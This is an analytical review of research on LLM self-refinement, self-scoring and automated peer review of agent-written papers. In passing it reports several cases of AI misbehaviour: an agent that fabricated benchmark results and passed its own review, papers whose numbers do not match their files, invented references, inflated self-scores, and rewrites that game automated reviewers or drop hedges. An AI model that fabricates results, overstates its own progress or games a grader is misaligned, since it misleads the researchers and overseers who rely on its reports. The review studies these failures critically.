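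Later results don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that self-bias is universal. In *RefusalBench* (2025), models checked test items that they and other models had generated. GPT-4o passed 100% of its own items, while other models passed 92% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 88% of its own items, while other models passed 97% of them. These are single measurements, so they don't show whether leniency grows over repeated rounds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found a related kind of growth, in which repeated self-improvement made a model more overconfident in its answers, most clearly by the fifth round.

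### What changes when someone names the faults

Newer studies have mostly tested whether quality improves and have not recorded the scores models give their own work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including bar exam questions, humanities essays and mathematics. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it satisfied all of them. In the self-refinement condition, a model could revise its answer over up to five turns without feedback, and it decided when to stop.

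Pass rates changed little between the first and fifth turns, by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest final rate, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, when more than two-thirds of their answers still failed. Deciding to stop is a rough form of self-evaluation, and these evaluations were usually too favorable.

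In the guided condition, the prompt told the model which checklist items its last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and o3-mini's from 19.5% to 98.2%. These figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. In a further test, Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by the fifth turn, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% without the checklist. When the prompt named only half of the missed items, models corrected those but left most of the others unchanged. The models therefore had more difficulty finding faults than fixing them.

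Two features of *RefineBench* may make self-refinement look worse than it is. The all-or-nothing pass mark hides partial progress, since an answer that improves from missing five items to missing one still fails. The self-refinement condition also has no separate critique step. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding such a step improved refinement on mathematics problems in most settings, though some gains were small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems.

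*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a larger benefit. A small Qwen model generated, refined and scored research ideas. Its average score was 3.9 for unrefined ideas and 6.4 when it refined every idea. Judge models from other families scored a blinded sample of 72 ideas and also favored the refined ones. Some of the increase is probably real, because naming a dataset, a baseline and a metric makes a vague idea more useful. But the scoring rubric rewarded those same details, and no human expert checked whether the refined ideas were better research.

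*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a research agent. Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, though they don't run experiments. Three models wrote and revised reports for 50 tasks, and GPT-5.2 graded each version against an expert-written rubric for that task.

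When the agents revised without outside feedback, their scores on a 100-point scale changed by +2.4 (GPT-4.1-mini), +0.1 (GPT-4.1) and −0.5 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). All three did more research, but their revisions lost about as much as they gained. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's revised reports met 199 criteria that the first versions had missed but failed 198 that the first versions had met, so the small change in its average score understates how much the reports changed.

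In the other condition, a model compared the criteria each report had met with those it had missed, and wrote advice about two or three weaknesses in the research. One round of this advice raised the scores by 15.4, 11.4 and 8.2 points respectively. The advice did not quote the rubric, so the agents had to find the missing evidence themselves, but the rubric determined both the advice and the grade.

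A second round of advice helped much less. GPT-4.1's reports lost 24% of the criteria they had already met, and its average score fell by 5.0 points. GPT-4.1-mini gained 1.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 4.0. Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to the system researching and writing the whole report again each time it revises. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations from one version to the next, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which lost 9% of the criteria it had met. In a report on the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, GPT-4.1 dropped a $500 million debt that the previous version had listed correctly. An agent that edits its draft in place may avoid some of these losses.

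The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the third version had averaged 45 points in the second, while those that got worse had averaged 66. Sabharwal and colleagues infer that another revision helps mainly when a report has a lot of room for improvement. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern, because they grouped the reports by their change from a noisy score.

### Has anyone repeated the essay experiment?

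No study appears to have repeated Pan and colleagues' comparison with human raters on models from 2025 or 2026. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026), a theoretical paper, still relies on two studies from 2024 as its evidence of in-context reward hacking.

*RefineBench* and the study of deep research agents provide outside scores before and after unguided revision, but a replication would also need the models' scores of their own work. Neither study asked for these, so it is unknown whether current models' self-scores would rise on the same answers.

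Wahi describes one case of divergence in a commercial system that used a judge's scores to revise a prompt. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23% to 80% because the explanations now used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. This differs from a loop that polishes a single document because the revised prompt stays in use for later inputs.

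A small pilot in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) is the closest recent test of an agent that judges its own progress. The agent worked on an open-ended task over many cycles, and simulated users that it could not inspect determined whether each change had helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no effect or did harm. When the agent's own judgments determined which changes to keep, the loop kept them all and ended 19% below its best result.

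A stricter judge that read the full output, the changes and its own past verdicts still misjudged many changes. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the output alone was enough to verify success, the same judge accepted no changes that made the results worse.

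## Do research agents' papers improve as much as their own scores say?

In two studies of research agents, an outside reviewer scored papers before and after revision, and its scores rose less than those of the reviewer that guided the revision. In AppliedScientist, the guiding reviewer's average rose by 1.16 points and the outside reviewer's by 0.65. In ScientistTwo, the guiding reviewer's average rose by 2.4 points and the outside reviewer's by 0.1. The outside reviewer in both studies was Stanford's automated reviewer, which reads only the manuscript. Other studies, including ResearchArena, have outside scores only for finished papers, but ResearchArena has the most detailed record of the agents' own assessments of their revisions.

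### Self-scores and finished papers in ResearchArena

In ResearchArena, three agents running on models from early 2026 each wrote 39 papers and reviewed their own work at three gates. The agents were Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5). Zhang and colleagues report the average change in self-score per round of revision at each gate. The table shows those changes alongside the outside results for the finished papers.

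| Agent | Self-score change, idea gate | Self-score change, experiment gate | Self-score change, paper gate | Manuscript-only score | Artifact-aware score | Papers that don't match their files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.6 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |
| Claude Code | +2.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |

The scores for finished papers run from 0 to 10. The artifact-aware score averages reviews by all three agents, including the one that wrote the paper. The last column counts papers in which the researchers' own inspection found numbers or settings that differ from those in the code and result files.

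Kimi Code's self-scores rose the most at the idea gate and overall, and its papers were the least reliable. Besides the mismatches, 72% of its papers had references that did not exist or had false details, compared with 36% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex. Averaged over the three gates, self-scores rose by 2.3 points for Kimi Code, 1.4 for Claude Code and 1.3 for Codex, and the agents' mismatch rates follow the same order. Three agents are too few to show that larger self-score gains go with less reliable papers, because two unrelated rankings of three agents would match exactly one time in six.

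The pattern also depends almost entirely on the idea gate. At the paper gate, Codex gained nearly as much as Kimi Code, although its papers had the fewest mismatches, and Claude Code gained nothing. It is not obvious how a generous review of an idea would lead to false numbers in a paper written hours later, but ambition may be the link. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 5.7 for Codex, and Zhang and colleagues believe that it planned more than it could carry out. If Kimi Code's critic gave higher scores to more ambitious proposals, the revisions could have raised the score and made the later stages harder. Zhang and colleagues do not analyze the critiques, so this is a guess.

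A more basic problem is that the self-scores measure change, while the outside scores measure only final quality, because no outsider scored the ideas, experiments or papers before revision. The outside results in the table can't show whether Kimi Code started with much worse ideas than Codex and improved them a lot, which would partly or wholly justify its +3.0, or didn't improve them at all.

Even the size of the self-score gains is uncertain. The averages are per round, so the total gain per paper can't be calculated without the number of rounds at each gate. The agents also revised only the drafts that scored below the threshold, so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of each gain.

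The figures for the experiment gate are still informative, because the three agents gained almost the same amount there. Self-scores rose in 78% of Codex's rounds, 88% of Claude Code's and 91% of Kimi Code's, but the finished experiments differed widely. Zhang and colleagues judged 82% of Kimi Code's papers to be underpowered, meaning that they used too few datasets, models or repeated runs for what they set out to show, compared with 41% of Codex's and 26% of Claude Code's. For all three agents, experimental rigor scored lowest among the nine qualities in the artifact-aware reviews. More hardware didn't help when Codex repeated the eight topics that need graphics processors on eight newer processors, as its average artifact-aware score on those topics fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

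One Kimi Code paper, about adapting image models to new conditions, passed these gates with fabricated results. The code contained target values for the benchmark results, and the paper's "measurements" were random variations around them. Several of the paper's analyses had no code or logs. The evidence of these problems was in the agent's own workspace when it reviewed its experiments.

Codex's low mismatch rate does not mean its papers were good. Zhang and colleagues think Codex avoided false results partly by attempting less. It presented many of its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, and one tested a single model on a single small set of images. The researchers judged that none of the agents' 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

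Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call self-refinement effective for ideas and experiments, citing self-scores from Claude Code and Kimi Code that rose by 2 to 3 points per round at those gates. This shows that the agents rated their work higher after revising it, but not that the work improved.

They also say that self-refinement is of limited use for the paper itself, with scores tending to stay the same or fall. This fits Claude Code, whose paper self-scores rose in 43% of rounds, stayed the same in 34% and fell in 23%. Since the average change was zero, the average fall must have been nearly twice as large as the average rise. The description does not fit Codex or Kimi Code, whose paper self-scores rose in 64% and 61% of rounds, with an average gain of about 1.5 points over all rounds.

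Claude Code's self-scores stayed flat, but its finished papers had the highest scores from both the manuscript-only and the artifact-aware reviewers, so the flat scores are not evidence that its revisions failed either. Its critic may have lowered scores more readily than the other agents' critics when a revision introduced a new fault.

### What a manuscript-only reviewer can tell

Much of the outside evidence on research agents comes from the Stanford reviewer, so its accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues' test, described earlier, used papers from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The gap between the Stanford reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers was only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

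The narrow scale makes it hard to tell accepted papers from rejected ones because scores also varied within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points among accepted papers and 0.75 among rejected ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The reviewer's written recommendations can also differ from its scores. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, slightly above the 5.34 of the rejected human papers. But when Zhang and colleagues read every review, they found that the text favored acceptance for 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the rejected human papers and 76% of the accepted ones. The difference between 41% and 52% could be chance, since Claude Code wrote only 39 papers. Still, the average scores alone would suggest that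 Claude Code writes papers at the level of a typical human submission, and the recommendations do not support that.

When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the files, average scores were lower than the Stanford reviewer's by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. This doesn't establish that file access lowered the scores, because the reviewers were also different, and stricter reviewers would give lower scores even without the files.

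Comparing topics within each agent avoids this problem, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out. Some ResearchArena topics, such as computer vision, need GPUs, and others, such as operating systems, do not. The Stanford reviewer scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher on GPU topics than on the others, while the artifact-aware reviewers scored them about the same. Kimi Code's papers on GPU topics scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when only the manuscript was reviewed, but 0.50 points lower when the files were included. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents know the conventions of these popular fields well enough to write a good-looking paper, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly.

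Kimi Code's highest manuscript-only score was 5.3, for a paper on training private models that will later be compressed, but all three artifact-aware reviewers, including Kimi Code itself, gave that paper 0.

Access to the files doesn't remove every shared preference. The Stanford reviewer and the agents both gave papers credit for reporting negative results honestly, which Zhang and colleagues think human reviewers would not count as a strength. An agent that learns to present a weak experiment as a careful negative result could therefore score higher with both kinds of reviewer.

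### Rejected papers, revised for five rounds

AppliedScientist comes closer to measuring improvement, because the same reviewers scored a paper before and after revision. In this system, from September 2026, a scientist agent starts with a paper that ICLR rejected, along with its code, and a reviewer agent reviews the revisions. In each round the scientist agent can change the code, add baselines, run experiments and rewrite the text. It keeps all its earlier drafts and reviews, including the scores. The reviewer agent sees only the latest manuscript and has no memory of previous rounds, so a label such as "revised version" or an old score cannot influence it.

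The developers ran five rounds on 30 papers under three conditions. In one, the scientist agent received the conference's original human reviews in the first round and the reviewer agent's comments in later rounds. In another, all the comments came from the reviewer agent. In the third, the scientist agent received the same general instruction every round to criticize its own manuscript as an expert would, list the needed improvements and make them.

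When the agent started from the human reviews, the guiding reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each, and the Stanford reviewer's rose from 5.50 to 6.15. The number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 12 to 30 with the guiding reviewer and from 3 to 19 with the Stanford reviewer. The developers take this as a sign that the papers really improved and that the agent was not just learning to please one reviewer.

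Both reviewers' scores rose, which is some evidence that the papers improved. If the revisions had only fitted the papers to the first reviewer's tastes, the second reviewer's scores should not have risen. The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret. They differ by 0.51 points, but the Stanford reviewer's narrow scale could account for all of that difference.

A rise of 0.65 points also looks suspiciously large on such a narrow scale, since it is more than twice the difference that Zhang and colleagues found between accepted and rejected human papers. The revised papers scored 6.15, well above the 5.59 average for accepted ICLR papers and level with the 6.1 that *ScientistTwo* reports for 64 "spotlight" papers, which ICML, another leading conference, had selected as especially good. The Stanford reviewer may give extra points for the kinds of material that an agent adds under review, such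 as more baselines and longer analyses, whether or not they make the paper more worth publishing. That seems more likely than the other possibility, that five rounds of revision, at a cost of about $65 per paper, turn a rejected paper into one of spotlight standard.

Reporting the best revision of each paper also raises the gain, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The developers give every score for ten randomly chosen papers. The guiding reviewer's average for those ten was 5.3 before revision. It rose by 0.5 points, to 5.8, after the fifth and last round, but by 1.3 points, to 6.6, if we take each paper's best revision. Some of the difference may be real, since a late revision can spoil a good draft. But the scores also moved up and down a lot. One paper on time series started at 7 and then received 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7.

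The two reviewers often disagreed about individual papers. Of the same ten papers, the Stanford score rose for seven, stayed the same for one and fell for two. One computer-vision paper's score rose from 4 to 6 with the guiding reviewer but fell from 5.6 to 5.4 with the Stanford reviewer.

Neither reviewer looked at the code. The guiding reviewer was instructed to leave code checks to others and concentrate on ideas, evidence and positioning. Both scores could therefore rise if a revision added an experiment with false results. This is a realistic concern because in ResearchArena, even Claude Code's papers did not match their files almost a third of the time.

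The agent dealt with 128 of 150 criticisms of execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence and unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 criticisms of the idea itself, which were mostly about novelty. This was partly because the scientist agent's instructions forbid it to replace a paper's central contribution and tell it to record as unresolved any criticism that would require doing so.

The third condition matters most for self-evaluation because the scientist agent relied on its own criticism. The reviewer agent still scored these papers, but the scientist agent never saw its comments or scores, so the scores count as outside scores. By these scores, the papers improved less than those in the two conditions with a reviewer, which suggests that an agent left to criticize itself makes less progress than one with a separate reviewer.

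This comparison has two weaknesses. First, in the other conditions, the agent followed advice from the same reviewer that scored its papers, so part of its lead over self-revision may come from fitting that reviewer's preferences. The developers could have tested this with the Stanford reviewer, but they used it only on the papers that began with human reviews, and no person rated the self-revised papers. Second, the self-revision instruction doesn't ask the agent for a score, so the experiment can show that self-revision helped less, but not whether the agent believed it had helped more than it did.

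### When the outside score stops rising

The guiding and outside reviewers' scores diverged more clearly in ScientistTwo, a system that takes a research problem from an existing paper and tries to improve on the best human method. Its guiding reviewer is a program called ScholarPeer. The developers also had the Stanford reviewer score the papers, but did not use its comments in the revisions. They report results at each stage for 49 papers based on ICML spotlight papers.

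| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer score | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Stanford score | Accepted by Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |

The developers accept that the rise in ScholarPeer's scores is unsurprising, since the agents were working from its reviews. They put more weight on the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate, which rose from 49% to 73% in the first round, a gain of 12 papers. This suggests that the first round improved the papers in some way that a second reviewer could detect. The average Stanford score rose by only 0.2 points, but the scores were so close together that a small increase could move many papers above the acceptance threshold.

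In the second round, however, ScholarPeer, the guiding reviewer, raised its average score by another 0.7 points and accepted seven more papers, while the Stanford reviewer's average fell by 0.1 and it accepted two fewer. A drop that small could easily be noise, so there is no good evidence that the papers got worse, but there is also no sign that they got better, despite ScholarPeer's higher scores.

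The Stanford reviewer's narrower spread of scores explains only part of the difference. Scores for the first drafts had a standard deviation of 2.2 points from ScholarPeer and 0.5 from the Stanford reviewer. In total, the papers' scores rose by about 1.1 standard deviations from ScholarPeer and about 0.2 from the Stanford reviewer. The stopping rule may account for some of the rest, since revision ended once ScholarPeer gave a paper an 8, even if it did so by chance.

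ScholarPeer gave the original human papers, which were ICML spotlights, an average score of 6.9. ScientistTwo's first drafts scored 1.7 points lower than the human papers, but after two rounds of revision they scored 0.7 points higher. On the Stanford reviewer's scale, revision barely narrowed the gap, from 0.5 points below the human papers to 0.4 points below.

False results are probably not the reason. The developers reran the code from this system's papers, and the reported scores held up in all 49 papers of the final version. The revisions may have added true but unnecessary material or addressed objections that only ScholarPeer would raise.

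Nine experienced human reviewers assessed 33 finished papers from ScientistTwo, based on work from the NeurIPS conference. They gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 for overall maturity and readiness for a leading conference. They rated the papers equal overall to accepted human papers, with the human papers slightly ahead on method and the agent's papers ahead on the range of experiments. ResearchArena's agents did much worse. But the reviewers never saw ScientistTwo's first drafts, so their ratings cannot show whether the simulated peer review helped. The system had selected its idea and completed its main experiments before that review began.

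High acceptance rates are easy to reach when the same reviewers judge paper after paper and their comments guide the revisions. In *LLM-REVal*'s simulated conference, every paper written by a language model had been accepted after two cycles of review and revision, and 95% of the papers written by people had been accepted after five. When almost every paper is eventually accepted, acceptance gives little information about a paper.

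### Close agreement on finished papers

Some developers defend their loop's scores by showing that outsiders rate the finished papers about as highly. But in an early comparison of this kind, in 2025, Agent Laboratory's automated reviewers gave 6.1 points to papers that doctoral students rated at 3.8.

In *Prompt-to-Paper*, Kamran, Amjad and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement. Their system writes bioinformatics papers and revises them over 60 short iterations. In most iterations it improves one weak aspect of the paper, and in every tenth it looks for a gap in the evidence and runs a new experiment. On five papers, the system's own average score rose from 45.6 to 63.6 out of 100. Three outside models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1) then gave the finished papers an average of 7.39 out of 10, and one human reviewer gave them 7.0.

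The average scores are similar, but the models and the human reviewer disagreed about individual papers. The three models put a paper on codon usage, meaning which of several equivalent pieces of genetic code an organism uses, in joint first place with 7.9. The human reviewer put it in joint last place with 6 and complained of fake references, empty brackets and a lack of figures. Across the five papers, the correlation between the human scores and the models' average is only about 0.3, although Kamran and colleagues write that the reviewers agreed on the ranking. The models' average also depends heavily on which models are included. GPT-4o gave a mean of 8.5, while the other two gave 6.9 and 6.7.

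The complaint about fake references is odd because Kamran and colleagues report no invalid citations in any of the papers. Their automatic check tests whether each citation number points to an entry in the list of papers the system retrieved, but not whether the printed reference has the right authors and title or whether the source supports the sentence. The human reviewer may have seen a problem that this check cannot find or may have been mistaken, and one reader's handwritten notes aren't enough to tell which.

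The 18-point rise is probably somewhat inflated. A DeepSeek model's judgment makes up 55% of the system's score. Another 20% comes from surface features such as the number of words, tables and mathematical expressions, so a longer paper can score higher without better science. The other 25% depends on how well the paper covers the key terms and sources in the collected literature. The loop also keeps a revision only if the score holds steady or rises, so some of the noise in the judge's scores shows up as progress.

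Real improvement is plausible too. An earlier version of the system, which only rewrote the text and stopped after 20 iterations, gained 1.7 points. The newer version, which also runs new experiments, gained about ten times as much, but it ran three times as many iterations. Kamran and colleagues report that in the one paper whose progress they plot, the score jumped most in the rounds that included an experiment, though the same scorer measured those jumps.

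The outside ratings can't separate these explanations. The loop's final score, 6.4 on a ten-point scale, was lower than the averages from both the outside models and the human reviewer, so the system does not seem to overrate its finished papers. The rise in the loop's score could still be mostly inflation. If the human reviewer would have given the first drafts 6.9, for example, almost none of the 18 points would reflect an improvement that reviewer could see. If the first drafts would have received 5, most of the rise could be real. The same four reviewers could have scored the first drafts, since the system saves a PDF of each paper before the loop begins, but they received only the finished versions.

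## Does revision improve the research or only the writing?

A revised paper can earn a higher score in three ways. Its substance may be better, because the agent ran a missing control or corrected a false claim. Its writing may be clearer, so that readers understand the same work with less effort. Or the paper may have gained features that the critic rewards but informed readers don't value, such as a favored phrase. If r is the quality of the research, w the quality of the writing and b the critic's bias, then the average rise over a loop, leaving noise aside, is

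s_T − s₀ = (r_T − r₀) + (w_T − w₀) + (b_T − b₀)

Only the last term is inflation. A rise in w is a real improvement, but it misleads anyone who takes the score as a measure of the research. A paper whose score rises from 5 to 6 because of a better introduction still has the same findings.

In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, grammar and punctuation were the only items on which GPT-3.5's self-scores and the human scores both kept rising, which hints at this kind of division. But the essays weren't based on data, so the experiment can't show how polishing the prose affects the facts.

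### Polishing a translation

A source text fixes what its translation should mean, so a reader can count errors of meaning separately from clumsy sentences. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs, including English to Czech and Japanese to Chinese, and then revise their own translations up to four times. Professional translators marked the errors in first and revised versions from four of the models, more than a million words in total.

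The table shows how the translators' scores, on scales that run to 100, changed when the model received only a general instruction to improve the translation.

| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |

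Fluency, style and the translators' overall impression improved for all four models. Accuracy fell slightly for three of them and improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, which had started with by far the lowest accuracy score. A weak first draft may contain errors obvious enough for the model that wrote it to find.

Tan and colleagues also hid the source text from DeepSeek-V3 and asked it to improve its translation without changing the meaning. The translation's accuracy score from an automated judge fell by 3.8 points, compared with 0.2 when the model could see the source. Fluency rose by similar amounts in both cases, 2.0 and 2.6 points. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore make the text more fluent without knowing what it was supposed to mean, but it needed the source to preserve the meaning. Telling the model to concentrate on accuracy raised the accuracy score by 1.0 point but made the overall gain smaller.

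A separate critique step worked no better than the general instruction. When DeepSeek-V3 listed the errors in its translation before revising, the translators' overall error score improved by 1.7 points, compared with 7.8 under the general instruction. For GPT-5.2, the two methods were about equal. The errors the models listed overlapped little with those the automated judge found. This is discouraging for research loops, where the revision depends on the model's own list of faults.

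In a further test, translators compared first and revised versions of DeepSeek-V3's passages side by side. They preferred the revision for fluency in 76% of comparisons and the original in 2%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the revision for accuracy, by 50% to 16%, even though the error counts for the same model showed no gain in accuracy. Excluding ties, the revision won 37 of 40 accuracy comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German. The Spanish revisions may have been more accurate, or the translators may have mistaken fluency for accuracy. If so, a referee who never sees the results files could make the same mistake.

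### A pull toward the reviser's own text

Tan and colleagues think that a model revises a text by moving it toward what the model would tend to write, and does little to find and fix specific faults. They offer three pieces of evidence.

If a model were looking for weak spots when revising a translation, it should mostly change the words it was least sure of originally. DeepSeek-V3 changed about 21% of its words, but its original confidence in a word predicted the changes no better than chance.

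When strong and weak models revised each other's translations, an automated judge scored DeepSeek-V3's translations at 85.7 points before revision and 75.9 after one revision by Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model. DeepSeek-V3 raised the weaker model's translations from 64.8 to 83.1 in one round and to 88.3 by the third. Each reviser moved the translations toward the quality of its own work. A model that revises its own draft starts near that level, and DeepSeek-V3 gained at most 4.1 points on its own translations.

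The last piece of evidence is a measurement of probability. Let p(y) be the probability that the reviser assigns to a text y on its own, and p(y | x) the probability it assigns to y as a translation of the source x. Averaged over the |y| tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, their logarithms are

s(y) = (1/|y|) log p(y)  and  s(y | x) = (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

After DeepSeek-V3 revised its translations sentence by sentence for four rounds, s(y) rose by 0.057 and s(y | x) fell by 0.175. This means the typical token became about 6% more likely as ordinary text and 16% less likely as a translation of the source. The difference s(y | x) − s(y), which measures how much the source helps to predict the translation, fell by 0.232.

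The rise in s(y) is stronger evidence than the fall in s(y | x). DeepSeek-V3 produced the first translation by choosing the most probable next word at each step, given the source, so almost any later change would lower s(y | x). The first translation was not already close to a maximum on s(y).

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar shift when models revised essays written by people. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had revised after getting feedback from experts. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then revised the same first drafts using the same feedback. On a map that places essays by their meaning, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in one direction, even when the models were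 told to make only minimal edits.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The edited sentence is grammatical, but its reason now contradicts its conclusion.

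The closest thing a research paper has to a source text is its code, logs and result files. An agent that polishes a manuscript without consulting them is in the same position as DeepSeek-V3 without the original book, and telling it to preserve the meaning may not be enough to keep the claims accurate. The comparison works best for revision rounds that change only the text, such as most of those at ResearchArena's writing gate.

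The comparison with translation works less well when the agent can run experiments, because the agent can then improve the results that its paper reports, while a translator can't improve the book. Accuracy is also only one part of a paper's substance, since an accurate report of a pointless experiment is of little use. Style matters more in a novel than in a methods section, so referees may not form the favorable overall impressions that the translators did.

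### Rewording a paper for an automated reviewer

A shift toward the reviser's style inflates a paper's score only if the critic rates that style higher than readers do. *LLM-REVal* simulated a conference with model reviewers. It offers a fairly direct test because its research agent predicted the results of its experiments without running them, so revisions could change the text but not add evidence.

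The simulation started with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The DeepSeek reviewer gave the human papers an average score of 5.9 and accepted 49% of them. It gave the model-written papers an average of 6.2 and accepted 78%, although their results were only predictions. Human annotators then compared 15 pairs where the reviewer had most strongly favored the model's paper. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the model's paper 33% of the time. Choosing the most extreme pairs exaggerates the disagreement, since some of those scores were probably extreme by chance, but it would not by itself make people prefer the human papers.

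The annotators also checked whether revision had dealt with the reviewers' complaints about 22 rejected model-written papers. Of the 230 complaints, 56 could not be resolved by editing the text, and 81 of the other 174 led to improvements in the relevant paragraphs. Revision therefore improved the text for only about a third of all the complaints, yet the reviewer accepted every paper within two cycles. Clearer text also does not improve the research if the experiment it describes was never run. The annotators looked only at the paragraphs that a complaint concerned, so they would have missed any new faults elsewhere.

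In a separate experiment in *LLM-REVal*, a model polished the wording of human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving their content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once it had polished 40% of the text. That gain of 0.25 points is about two-thirds of the 0.36 points that rejected human papers gained from review-guided revision, though the two sets of papers differed. No human rated the polished papers, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing.

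*LLM-REVal* compared the reviewer's scores with features of the writing in 200 papers. Model-written papers were shorter, had a more varied vocabulary and used more complex words, and papers with these features tended to score higher. The features may not have caused the higher scores, because any other difference between model-written and human papers could produce the same pattern. The features also overlap. Distinct words made up 43% of the text in model-written papers and 26% in human ones, but part of that difference is due to length, because shorter texts repeat words less often.

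Tone also seemed to matter. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as words about risks and biases, scored lower, while model-written papers with more such words scored higher. *LLM-REVal* attributes this to framing, since the model-written abstracts stayed positive even when they discussed problems. The 5% of human papers that the reviewer still rejected after five rounds of revision included many on critical topics. ICLR's human reviewers had scored them around 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one. This is some evidence of unfairness, though most papers with a 5 are borderline at best.

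Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested rewording on a larger scale. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave a model the full text and an automated review of each. The model rewrote each paper once, without new experiments, for about 25 cents. Four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models made 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Regression to the mean can't explain the rise, because Baumann and colleagues chose the papers at random and rescored all of them.

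Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions, measured from numerical representations of the text, rose by 6.5%. This would be expected if the models rewrote the papers in their own style. Both rewriting models were OpenAI's, and OpenAI's reviewing models tended to raise their scores more than Anthropic's did, although reviewers can also differ in how strongly they respond to any change.

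Baumann and colleagues regard the gain as gaming. Most of the edits were stylistic, with more hedging words such as "may" and more emphatic words such as "robust". The deeper edits were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support. However, the word counts alone don't rule out better writing. Baumann and colleagues accept that models can make papers more readable, and their main results include no human ratings of the rewritten versions. The 0.45-point gain could therefore include some real improvement in clarity, though no new findings.

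### When better wording changes the claim

Polishing can also make the research less accurate. Removing a hedge, a word or phrase that limits a claim (such as "suggests" in place of "shows"), can turn a careful statement into a false one. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 three short scientific paragraphs with appropriate hedges, along with the data behind them, and asked the models to make the paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal.

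All 45 revisions weakened the link between claims and evidence by removing a hedge, adding a superlative, or adding an unsupported number. GPT-4o mini removed 96 hedges in 30 revisions and GPT-5.2 removed 55 in 15, an average of more than three per revision for each model. GPT-4o mini added 54 superlatives and other promotional terms, while GPT-5.2 added only two.

Jha and colleagues then repeated the test with rules that tied every claim to the supplied data. The superlatives disappeared, and the number of lost hedges fell to 29 and 11, but 28 of the 45 revisions still strengthened at least one claim. These are preliminary results on invented paragraphs. The program that counted the words could not distinguish a necessary hedge from a redundant one. The request for compelling prose also encouraged stronger claims, which an ordinary request for clarity might not.

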